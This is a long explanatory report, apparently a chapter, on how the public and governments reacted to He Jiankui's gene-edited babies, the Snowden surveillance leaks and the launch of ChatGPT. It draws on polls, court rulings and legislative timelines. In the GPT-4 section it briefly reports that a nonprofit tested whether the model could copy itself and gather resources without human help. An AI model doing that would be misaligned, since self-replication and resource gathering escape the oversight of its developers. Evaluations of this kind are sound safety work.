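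Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, met him at her hotel in Hong Kong that morning. He seemed surprised by the criticism and asked whether he should mention the babies in his talk at all. Two days later he spoke for 20 minutes and took questions for 40, disclosing the second pregnancy while more than a million people watched online. He then went back to Shenzhen and did not speak in public again before his trial.

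### Three days to an order, a year to a sentence

His peers condemned him almost at once. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the research "crazy". His university said it had known nothing about the work, and the hospital named on the ethics approval said someone had probably forged the signatures. At the summit, co-chair David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

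The Chinese state had been one of He Jiankui's backers. Shenzhen had reportedly given him $6 million, which he used to launch his DNA-sequencing company, and the central government had chosen him for its Thousand Talents programme. On 29 November, three days after the news broke, the government ordered his team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The Guangdong investigators announced their findings on 21 January 2019, and his university dismissed him the same day, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*.

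On 30 December 2019 a district court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended term of 18 months. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that all three pleaded guilty and that the court said they had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

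Lei and Qiu welcomed the punishment but called it ridiculous to reduce the first heritable editing of human beings to a case of unlicensed medicine. A ministry's 2003 rules banned editing embryos for reproduction, but breaking them was not a crime. Practising medicine without a licence was a crime, and none of the three defendants had a licence. Liu (2020) notes in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* that Chinese law treats an offence with a sentence of three years or less as minor, and that similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

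If the team had included licensed doctors, the prosecution might have failed. Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno explain in The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* that convicting a doctor of malpractice requires proof that a patient died or suffered grave harm. Harm from an edited gene might not appear for decades.

### New laws in China

Before 2018, no Chinese law dealt directly with editing human embryos. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scandal sped up legislation, and is the source for most of the measures below. The first criminal rule aimed at embryo editing took effect a little over two years after He's experiment became public.

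| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Research on human genes and embryos must follow state rules and must not endanger health or violate ethics; people who break it can face civil liability |
| 2020 | Biosecurity Law | Biotechnology research must conform to ethical principles |
| March 2021 | Criminal Law Amendment XI takes effect | Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo is a crime, with up to seven years in prison |
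| March 2022 | Communist Party and government guidelines on ethics in science | Set out principles and the duties of a national ethics committee |
| July 2024 | Science ministry guidelines on human genome editing | Rule out clinical research on heritable editing for the time being |

The criminal amendment settles the main complaint about the trial, since prosecutors can now charge someone with implanting an edited embryo. Most remaining gaps are in prevention. China has no single law on embryo editing like Britain's Act of 1990, and Peng and colleagues find it unclear which agency is in charge. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, also criticize the overlap between agencies and add that patients and the public have little say in drafting the rules.

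Peng and colleagues were most concerned about ethics review. Researchers needed approval only from their own institution's committee, which might not be able to judge something as serious as editing embryos for reproduction. A researcher working in secret could avoid review altogether. In 2019 the health ministry proposed requiring national approval for high-risk trials, including gene editing, but the draft's penalties were only administrative, such as fines and the loss of a licence.

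### The call for a moratorium

Doctors and scientists abroad could condemn the experiment but had no power to prevent another. In 2019 a group including Eric Lander and two of the leading developers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They still supported using gene editing in laboratory research on embryos and to treat patients.

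No worldwide moratorium followed. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had already declined to call for a ban. In their closing statement, they said the risks were too great to permit trials now, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the steps that would lead to trials. American and British science academies then set up a commission with members from ten countries, which published 11 recommendations in 2020 on how heritable editing might one day reach the clinic. The World Health Organization appointed a committee of 18, which could advise governments but not bind them. In a 2021 report, the committee proposed ethical principles and ways to govern the technology.

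Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped organise the summit, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who had ignored a Chinese ban. A moratorium might still have changed the behaviour of the people around him, several of whom disapproved but didn't know whether there was anyone they should tell.

National rules against heritable editing were already widespread. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had policies against it and none allowed it. At least one scientific body later relaxed its position. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

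### What people thought

The poll that He Jiankui commissioned came out in the weeks before the reveal. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangdong questioned 4,196 members of the public and 575 people with HIV. Sixth Tone's *Two-Thirds of Chinese Support Gene Editing, Survey Says* reports that 68% supported the research, development and application of gene editing, rising to 89% among those with HIV. China Daily's *Majority supports gene editing for treatment, prevention* reports that 95% of the HIV-positive group backed its use to prevent HIV. Nearly 70% of the public opposed non-medical uses such as raising intelligence.

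These figures are weak evidence of what people in China thought about editing embryos. The respondents were 24 years old on average, and only a minority answered all four factual questions about gene editing correctly. *Chinese Public Attitudes on Gene Editing* (Chen and Zhang, 2018) describes support for treating "adults and children". The survey questions were about people likely to develop fatal genetic diseases, but the twins had no genetic disease.

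Reactions to the experiment itself were much more hostile, at least among online commenters. Congning Ni, Zhijun Yin and colleagues studied posts on Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and the Chinese platform Weibo. Among commenters who took a clear side, opposition reached at least 86% on one or more of these sites, according to VUMC News' *Science spills onto social media* (2022). People who post about a scandal don't represent the public as a whole, so this figure can't be compared directly with the poll. By 2021 the anger had mostly passed in China. Peng and colleagues classified 17,523 online messages about embryo editing from 2021 and December 2020, and found 88% neutral and 7% angry.

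In Japan the news seems to have damaged the reputation of gene editing in general. For *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* (2020), Watanabe, Saito and colleagues surveyed different groups of people in 2016, early 2018 and early 2019. The share who had at least heard of the technology rose from 29% in 2016 to 52% in 2019. Among those who knew of it, positive attitudes fell from 46% to 28%. The researchers changed the format of the questions after 2016, so the two later surveys are easier to compare. Between them, the share worried about adopting the technology rose from 64% to 74%, and the share who could not see the reason for adopting it rose from 24% to 38%. Some of this shift may have come from people who first heard of gene editing through the scandal and had little reason to like it.

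American opinion showed no similar drop. In a Pew survey earlier in 2018, 60% of adults thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to reduce the lifetime risk of serious disease. In December, weeks after the reveal, an AP-NORC poll of 1,067 adults found that about two-thirds supported editing embryos to prevent disease or disability (Quartz, *Two-thirds of Americans support gene editing in human embryos*). *Human Genetic Engineering* (AP-NORC, 2018) also reported strong opposition to altering intelligence or eye colour. The poll's wording differed from Pew's, but a large backlash against medical editing would probably have shown up.

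### Why he expected approval

He Jiankui had some grounds for thinking that people would accept his work. IVF had caused a scandal at first but later earned a Nobel Prize, and his poll seemed to show that the public was ready for the next step. In February 2017 a committee of the American national academies had concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. When Charo asked him at dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood those principles, he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Charo was taken aback, because the criteria called for an unmet medical need and critics had repeatedly told him there wasn't one.

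Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, holds the academies partly responsible. He argues that a small group of experts took it upon themselves to set limits for everyone and then failed to make those limits clear enough. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, replied that nothing in it gave He Jiankui permission. The dates support Hynes up to a point, since the project began eight months before the report appeared. But the application for ethics approval came within weeks of the report, and a researcher looking for permission could find some encouragement in the fact that it did not rule out such work.

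At a meeting in California in January 2017, He Jiankui himself said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he submitted his application to the hospital.

He Jiankui's main mistake was to treat approval of editing against disease as approval of this experiment. The first people to judge it were specialists, who knew about sperm washing and could understand his slides. Many of them wanted embryo editing to continue and thought he had endangered its future. His secrecy also damaged his legitimacy. Edwards had argued for IVF in public for nine years before Louise Brown was born, and anyone could then see that she was healthy. The twins' identities are secret, for good reason, and outsiders have had no reliable news of their health. Chinese censors removed posts in which people asked what had happened to them, according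 to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

In January 2019, He Jiankui wrote to the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut that he had "pushed too quickly" without an open discussion with regulators, scientists and the public.

### 2025 and 2026

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. Officials had barred him for life from working in assisted reproduction. Even before his release, some Chinese commentators had expressed sympathy for him as a farmer's son who had worked his way up, and hoped he would use his skills again. Zhu and Moreno doubt that these commentators knew about the forged approval, because the public had seen so little of the case. He Jiankui has since returned to research and become prominent on social media, where he defends his work.

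Others are now pursuing embryo editing openly. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (June 2026) reported that researchers had used base editing on human embryos. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. This avoids the kind of damage that most worried Wang and Yang, but it can still make unwanted changes.

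The medical argument for editing embryos is also stronger than it was in 2018. Doctors already use gene editing to treat people with severe inherited diseases, but those patients can still pass the mutation on to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explained in July 2026. Editing an embryo could prevent that, although many couples at risk of passing on a mutation can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The United States and China still have policies against heritable editing.

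China's national regulations on clinical research with new biomedical technologies took effect in May 2026, seven years after the health ministry's first draft. Recent cases suggest how much depends on enforcement. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died within days of receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. Her parents had paid the researchers $860,000. Qiu (2026) reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that the hospital had approved the treatment before tests of similar ones in monkeys showed liver and kidney damage. The consent form did not mention the risk of death, and the team published its laboratory results a year later without disclosing the girl's death. *Science* revealed the case in July 2026, a city investigation confirmed the failures in November, and the lead scientist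 lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026).

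## The Snowden leaks on mass surveillance, 2013

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The agency had planned never to disclose that it collected Americans' phone records, whereas He Jiankui had planned to announce his work. On 6 June *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* described how the NSA obtained emails and other data from large internet companies. On 9 June the source identified himself as Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor who had worked for the agency in Hawaii and was now in Hong Kong.

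Snowden first contacted a journalist in December 2012, according to Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026). In May 2013 he gave the film-maker Laura Poitras and the journalist Barton Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive of about 50,000 documents. News organisations then decided what to publish and when, so the disclosures continued for years, with the last document published on 29 May 2019.

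American prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act within weeks of the leaks, and he flew to Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum. Intelligence contractors had little legal protection as whistleblowers in 2013, a gap that also matters for people working at AI companies.

### The two programmes and who approved them

The phone programme collected records of which number called which, when and for how long, but not the conversations. Analysts could start from a suspect's number, find every number in contact with it, and then look at the contacts of those numbers. To do this quickly, they wanted everyone's records in one place.

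President George W. Bush's administration started collecting the call records after the attacks of 11 September 2001, claiming the president had the power to do so on his own. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) recounts how the administration secretly changed its legal argument in 2006. The new argument relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually heard only the government's side, agreed that practically all call records could count as relevant. It renewed its approval about every 90 days.

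The internet programme, PRISM, relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Section 702 allows intelligence agencies to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the results. The secret court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year, and the government can then order companies to hand over the targets' communications. If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant.

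Section 702 was a public law, although few people knew how the government used it. The government had kept its interpretation of Section 215 secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew of the interpretation but could not describe it. He warned in 2011 that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Less than three months later the Verizon order showed that this was untrue.

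### American opinion, 2013 to 2015

Americans were less stunned than Wyden expected, perhaps because they had heard something similar before. Newspapers had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of people, though the government confirmed it only after Snowden's leak. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) found that 27% of Americans followed the phone-records story very closely in the first week. 33% had followed the 2006 reports that closely.

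The same survey, conducted on 6–9 June, found that 56% considered the phone programme acceptable and 41% considered it unacceptable. Other pollsters found more opposition than support that month. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares Pew's 15-point margin in favour with margins against of 20 points in a CBS News poll and 16 points in a Gallup poll. Techdirt's *Majority Of Americans Okay With NSA Dragnet* adds a Rasmussen survey of likely voters with an even more negative result.

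| Poll | Date | How the question described the surveillance | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | June 2013 | Secret collection of millions of Americans' phone records, whether or not anyone suspected them | 26% | 59% |
| Pew and *The Washington Post* | 6–9 June 2013 | Secret court orders to track millions of Americans' calls, to investigate terrorism | 56% | 41% |
| Pew and *USA Today* | 12–16 June 2013 | Collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 48% | 47% |
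| Pew | July 2013 | Same wording | 50% | 44% |
| Pew | January 2014 | Same wording | 40% | 53% |
| Pew | Winter 2014–15 | Monitoring American citizens' communications | 40% | 57% |

Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) tested how much wording affected support for surveillance. Interviewers gave 2,002 adults different descriptions of a data collection programme and asked whether they would favour it. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Support was 41% when the programme was described as collecting only dates, times, numbers and addresses, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was 16% when the programme was described as collecting recordings or the text of emails, with no mention of courts or terrorism. The first-week question had mentioned both, which helps explain its favourable result.

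More people opposed than favoured every version in the experiment, yet another Pew survey that month found 50% approving of the government's actual data collection and 44% disapproving. Pew's researchers suggested that people judge something the government is already doing differently from something it might do. If so, a programme built in secret gets some support that an open proposal would not. But the surveys also differed in other ways. As Lincoln Daily News (2013) pointed out, the question about the existing programme did not say that the communications were in the United States, and some people may have pictured foreigners.

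Few pollsters repeated a question word for word, so Pew's series on the government's collection of telephone and internet data is the best guide to how opinion changed. Approval did not fall in the first two months, but it dropped ten points by January 2014 as newspapers continued to publish documents, so people did not simply get used to the surveillance.

Opinion also depended on who was president. In January 2006, under Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats did. The questions described different programmes, and the earlier programme involved listening to calls without court approval, so the figures are not directly comparable. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) provides a closer comparison. Between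 2006 and 2013, the share of Republicans who said they would feel their privacy had been violated if the government had their records rose from 28% to 68%. Among Democrats it fell from 77% to 53%.

Many people approved of the leak but not of the leaker. In the same June survey, 49% said the leak served the public interest and 44% said it harmed it. In addition, 54% wanted a criminal case against the person responsible. Adults under 30 were the most sympathetic, and 60% of them said the leak served the public interest.

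### Germany and other allies

The American debate was mostly about Americans' privacy, although Section 702 targeted foreigners. In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, and she told Obama that spying among friends was unacceptable. A poll for the German broadcaster ARD that November found that only 35% of Germans considered the United States a trustworthy partner and that 60% called Snowden a hero.

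Pew's surveys abroad suggest that the leaks hurt the United States' reputation for respecting civil liberties more than its overall image. The share of Germans who thought the American government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014, and in Brazil from 76% to 51%. But Germans' general opinion of the United States hardly changed.

The German parliament opened an inquiry in 2014, and the government expelled the CIA's top official in Berlin that summer. The inquiry embarrassed Germany by revealing that its own foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA and spied on European allies.

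### What changed by the end of 2015

Obama appointed a five-person review group that included a former acting head of the CIA. Its December 2013 report made 46 recommendations and concluded that the phone programme had not been essential to preventing attacks. The first binding rule came in early 2014, about eight months after the leak. The secret court began to require its approval before analysts searched the records for a particular number, except in emergencies, but the bulk collection continued.

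Congress took longer. A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014, but lawmakers had to return to the subject because Section 215 was due to expire at the start of June 2015. On 7 May, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the section had never authorised mass collection of phone records. The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it left Congress time to act. Section 215 lapsed briefly before Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, almost two years after the first story.

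Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. This ended indiscriminate collection, though Schneier and Cohn stress that the government could still obtain a huge number of domestic phone records. In 2017 the NSA reported 40 targets under the new system but collected more than 500 million call records. It stopped using the system in 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

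The first big change for people outside the United States came from a European court. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained in 2013 that Facebook's transfers of his data to America exposed it to the surveillance Snowden had revealed. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement thousands of companies used to send personal data across the Atlantic. European and American officials negotiated a replacement, which the same court struck down in 2020. They negotiated another in 2023. The rulings disrupted business and led Washington to make some promises, but PRISM continued.

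Companies could act without waiting for a law. Google encrypted the links between its data centres after reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped them. In 2014 Apple changed its iPhone software so that the company could not unlock most of the data on a phone. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. These companies had been named in the leaks or feared losing foreign customers, so protecting their users' privacy also served their commercial interests.

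### The government's case that the leaks did damage

American officials argued that Snowden had shown terrorists and rival states how to avoid surveillance. Clapper told senators in January 2014 that Snowden had committed the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. In 2016 he said the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, which people who wanted better privacy considered a benefit.

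The House Intelligence Committee made a broader case in 2016, saying that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with individual privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to foreign governments. The claim about these programmes is the strongest part of the government's case, since some published stories were about ordinary spying on other countries. But the committee's total is about thirty times the size of the archive Snowden gave Poitras and Gellman, and copying a document is not the same as giving it to an enemy. Most of the evidence of harm is still classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage followed.

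Officials said that the exposed programmes had helped disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found in January 2014 that the phone programme had not made a concrete difference in any case involving a threat to the United States. Six months later it judged Section 702 valuable and its core lawful. The contrast between the two findings probably helped Section 702 survive.

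### Section 702 from 2018 to 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018. By then the NSA had stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. Masnick and Cushing, of the technology site Techdirt, welcome that change but argue that abuse continued. At the next deadline, Congress extended the law to April 2024, and the Biden administration then got the secret court to approve another year of surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, objected in a statement that the programme could now continue even if Congress refused to renew the law.

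The 2024 renewal lasted two years. CyberScoop reports that its supporters point to 56 changes it made after hundreds of thousands of improper searches were discovered, while critics feared that other changes had expanded the power. Congress narrowly rejected a requirement that agents get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications.

By 2026 the programme had nearly 350,000 foreign targets, according to WRVO's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement blocked longer renewals in April, and Congress passed two short extensions. President Donald Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had usually supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte had the job, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S.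 spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Democratic support was already weakening before this, and in November 2025 Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had predicted that his party would be less willing to vote for renewal, according to The Record's *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier lift' next time* (2025).

On 12 June 2026 Section 702 expired for the first time since 2008. Collection continued because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law keeps existing orders in force. The government said that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the programme, but a month later Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress. If lawmakers do nothing before the orders run out on 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order,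 based on probable cause, for each target.

### Reform or legalisation?

The leak produced real reform on Americans' phone records. The NSA lost a collection programme that it had run for over a decade, because people could finally challenge it in court. Earlier lawsuits had failed largely because nobody could prove that the government had collected their records. The published Verizon order gave that proof to the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, which brought the case that the appeals court decided in 2015.

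Governments tended to legalise surveillance of foreigners, and the United States began doing so before Snowden. Newspapers exposed Bush's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and Section 702 then legalised tactics that his administration had already used, according to Al Jazeera's *US Congress extends controversial surveillance power under FISA for 10 days*. After 2013 Congress could no longer claim not to know how agencies used the law, and it twice renewed the law for several years at a time. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 explicitly authorised bulk surveillance that GCHQ had carried out under vague older laws, and added approval by judges. Germany passed a law for its foreign intelligence service the same year, though its constitutional court rejected much of it in 2020.

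Legalisation brought some control, because a law that names a power can also limit it, and an expiry date forces politicians to defend the power again. In the United States, however, whether they defend it has depended heavily on which party trusts the president, and the 2026 lapse owed more to Trump and Pulte than to Snowden's disclosures.

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new members took their seats. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes argued for acting quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden, who was still in the Senate and demanding a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's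 Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

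## ChatGPT, 2022, and DeepSeek-R1, 2025

The two AI releases in this section surprised people even though the companies behind them had published most of the research, whereas the NSA had hidden its phone programme from almost everyone. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. Several governments were writing rules for AI within a year of ChatGPT's launch, but after R1 they talked mostly about competing with China.

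### What OpenAI had published and what it had not

A large language model learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. OpenAI (2022) explained that, to turn one into a chatbot, trainers wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. It had already described this method in a paper on an earlier model, InstructGPT. ChatGPT's underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, and programmers could already pay to use similar models.

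When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had already finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, three months earlier, in August 2022. It kept this secret until March 2023, when it published the *GPT-4 System Card*. In the meantime, it engaged more than 50 experts, most with ties to English-speaking Western countries, to look for dangers in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

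While the public argued about ChatGPT that winter, OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and a small group of testers knew that a better model, GPT-4, already existed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on GPT-4 when it opened to its first users in February 2023, but Microsoft confirmed this only when OpenAI announced the model on 14 March. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it was trained, so outside specialists could not follow the company's work as closely as they had with GPT-3.

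### A quiet launch

OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. According to a *Forbes* report quoted by Willison (2025), employees were unimpressed by the chatbot, and that autumn the company shelved it to work on versions for specific fields. It reversed the decision in November, after those versions failed to catch on with staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced ChatGPT on Twitter as "an early demo of what's possible". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. Others bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

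Some of the directors responsible for supervising OpenAI did not know about the launch in advance either, so they had no say in the company's most important release. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a member at the time, later said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Toner presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman and two other executives also sat on the board. She was defending her part in dismissing Altman in November 2023, so she had a reason to emphasise that the board was not told. Managers who expected a minor demonstration may not have thought it worth mentioning to the board.

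These accounts are hard to reconcile with Rauchfleisch and colleagues' description of the launch as a carefully staged media event. Most of the publicity seems to have come from users, who filled Twitter with screenshots of their conversations. By January 2023 ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). UBS called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. By mid-2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026).

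### Early reactions

The first people to write about ChatGPT online mostly liked it. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) analysed about three million English posts about chatbots, image generators and similar tools, and inferred users' occupations from their profiles. Sentiment was generally positive, and more so in occupations more exposed to AI, which is not what one would expect if people mainly feared for their jobs. Illustrators were much more negative. Their main objection was that companies had used artists' work illegitimately to build image generators.

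Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people with writing jobs tended to join the conversation about ChatGPT itself late and with scepticism, while people with programming or mathematical jobs were more often early enthusiasts. Both studies cover only people who chose to post on Twitter, where many users work in technology.

Schools were among the first institutions to restrict ChatGPT. New York City's education department blocked it on school networks in January 2023 over concerns about cheating and wrong answers, then dropped the ban in May.

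### Two surveys from before and after

Two research teams had surveyed people about AI in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, and asked the same questions again in mid-2023.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of Swiss adults, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 in July and August 2023. A polling company ran both surveys with quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics and on education and politics. Respondents read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars. For each of seven decisions, they then rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and chose how much control a human should have. The decisions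 were detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing someone for a job interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples and obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Officials said whether they agreed that the government should regulate AI, what effects they expected from it, and which policies they thought would help the country.

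| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss adults: an AI decision is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Swiss adults: an AI decision is "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Swiss adults: only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| US local officials: the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republican officials: the government should regulate AI | 43% | 68% |
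| Democratic officials: the government should regulate AI | 75% | 84% |
| US local officials: AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The Swiss figures are averages over the seven decisions. Most answers in both years favoured some combination of human and machine, but their share fell from 72% to 67%. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees and fell among people with less education. It fell significantly among women for five of the seven decisions, but among men only for loans.

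By the second Swiss survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and about 45% had tried it. But few people would use a chatbot to set insurance premiums or release prisoners, and the definition of AI that respondents read did not mention chatbots, so people seem to have become warier of AI in general. Some may have trusted other systems less after seeing ChatGPT invent facts, while others may only have read the news, which was carrying far more stories about AI.

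The officials' answers were less consistent. They became much keener on regulation, but their support for particular policies, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots, did not change significantly. The effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly either. More than half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. In Kingdon's terms, they had recognised a problem without settling on a proposal. Republicans shifted more than Democrats in the raw figures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

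Neither survey shows that ChatGPT caused these changes. Both teams questioned different people in each year, so they could not track changes in individuals' opinions, and they had no comparison group unexposed to the launch. Two measurements also can't show whether opinion was already changing before the launch. Much else happened between the two surveys in each study, including the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion in 2022 and of GPT-4 in 2023. While the officials were answering the second survey, Altman urged a Senate committee to support licensing for powerful AI models, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

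In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By August 2023 it was 52%. If ChatGPT caused the increase, it probably did so mostly through months of use, news stories and warnings, and much less through the initial surprise.

People kept using the technology as concern grew. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites one survey in which 40% of the British public had used a language model in 2025 and another in which 58% had done so in 2026.

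### Italy's ban and the pause letter

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the first major order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after the launch. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain that the Garante had opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative after heavy press coverage and a data breach on 20 March. The breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. D'Emilio and O'Brien's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* reported that the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data "until ChatGPT respects privacy". OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

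The ban lasted about four weeks. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain its use of data more clearly, give users and non-users more control over their data, and change its legal justification for training. It made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April.

Italy could act quickly because it already had a regulator, the Garante, and a law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. That law let the Garante address privacy, but not most other concerns about AI. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* reports that a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court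 ruled that Italy lacked jurisdiction, but did not clear OpenAI of breaking the rules.

Just before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

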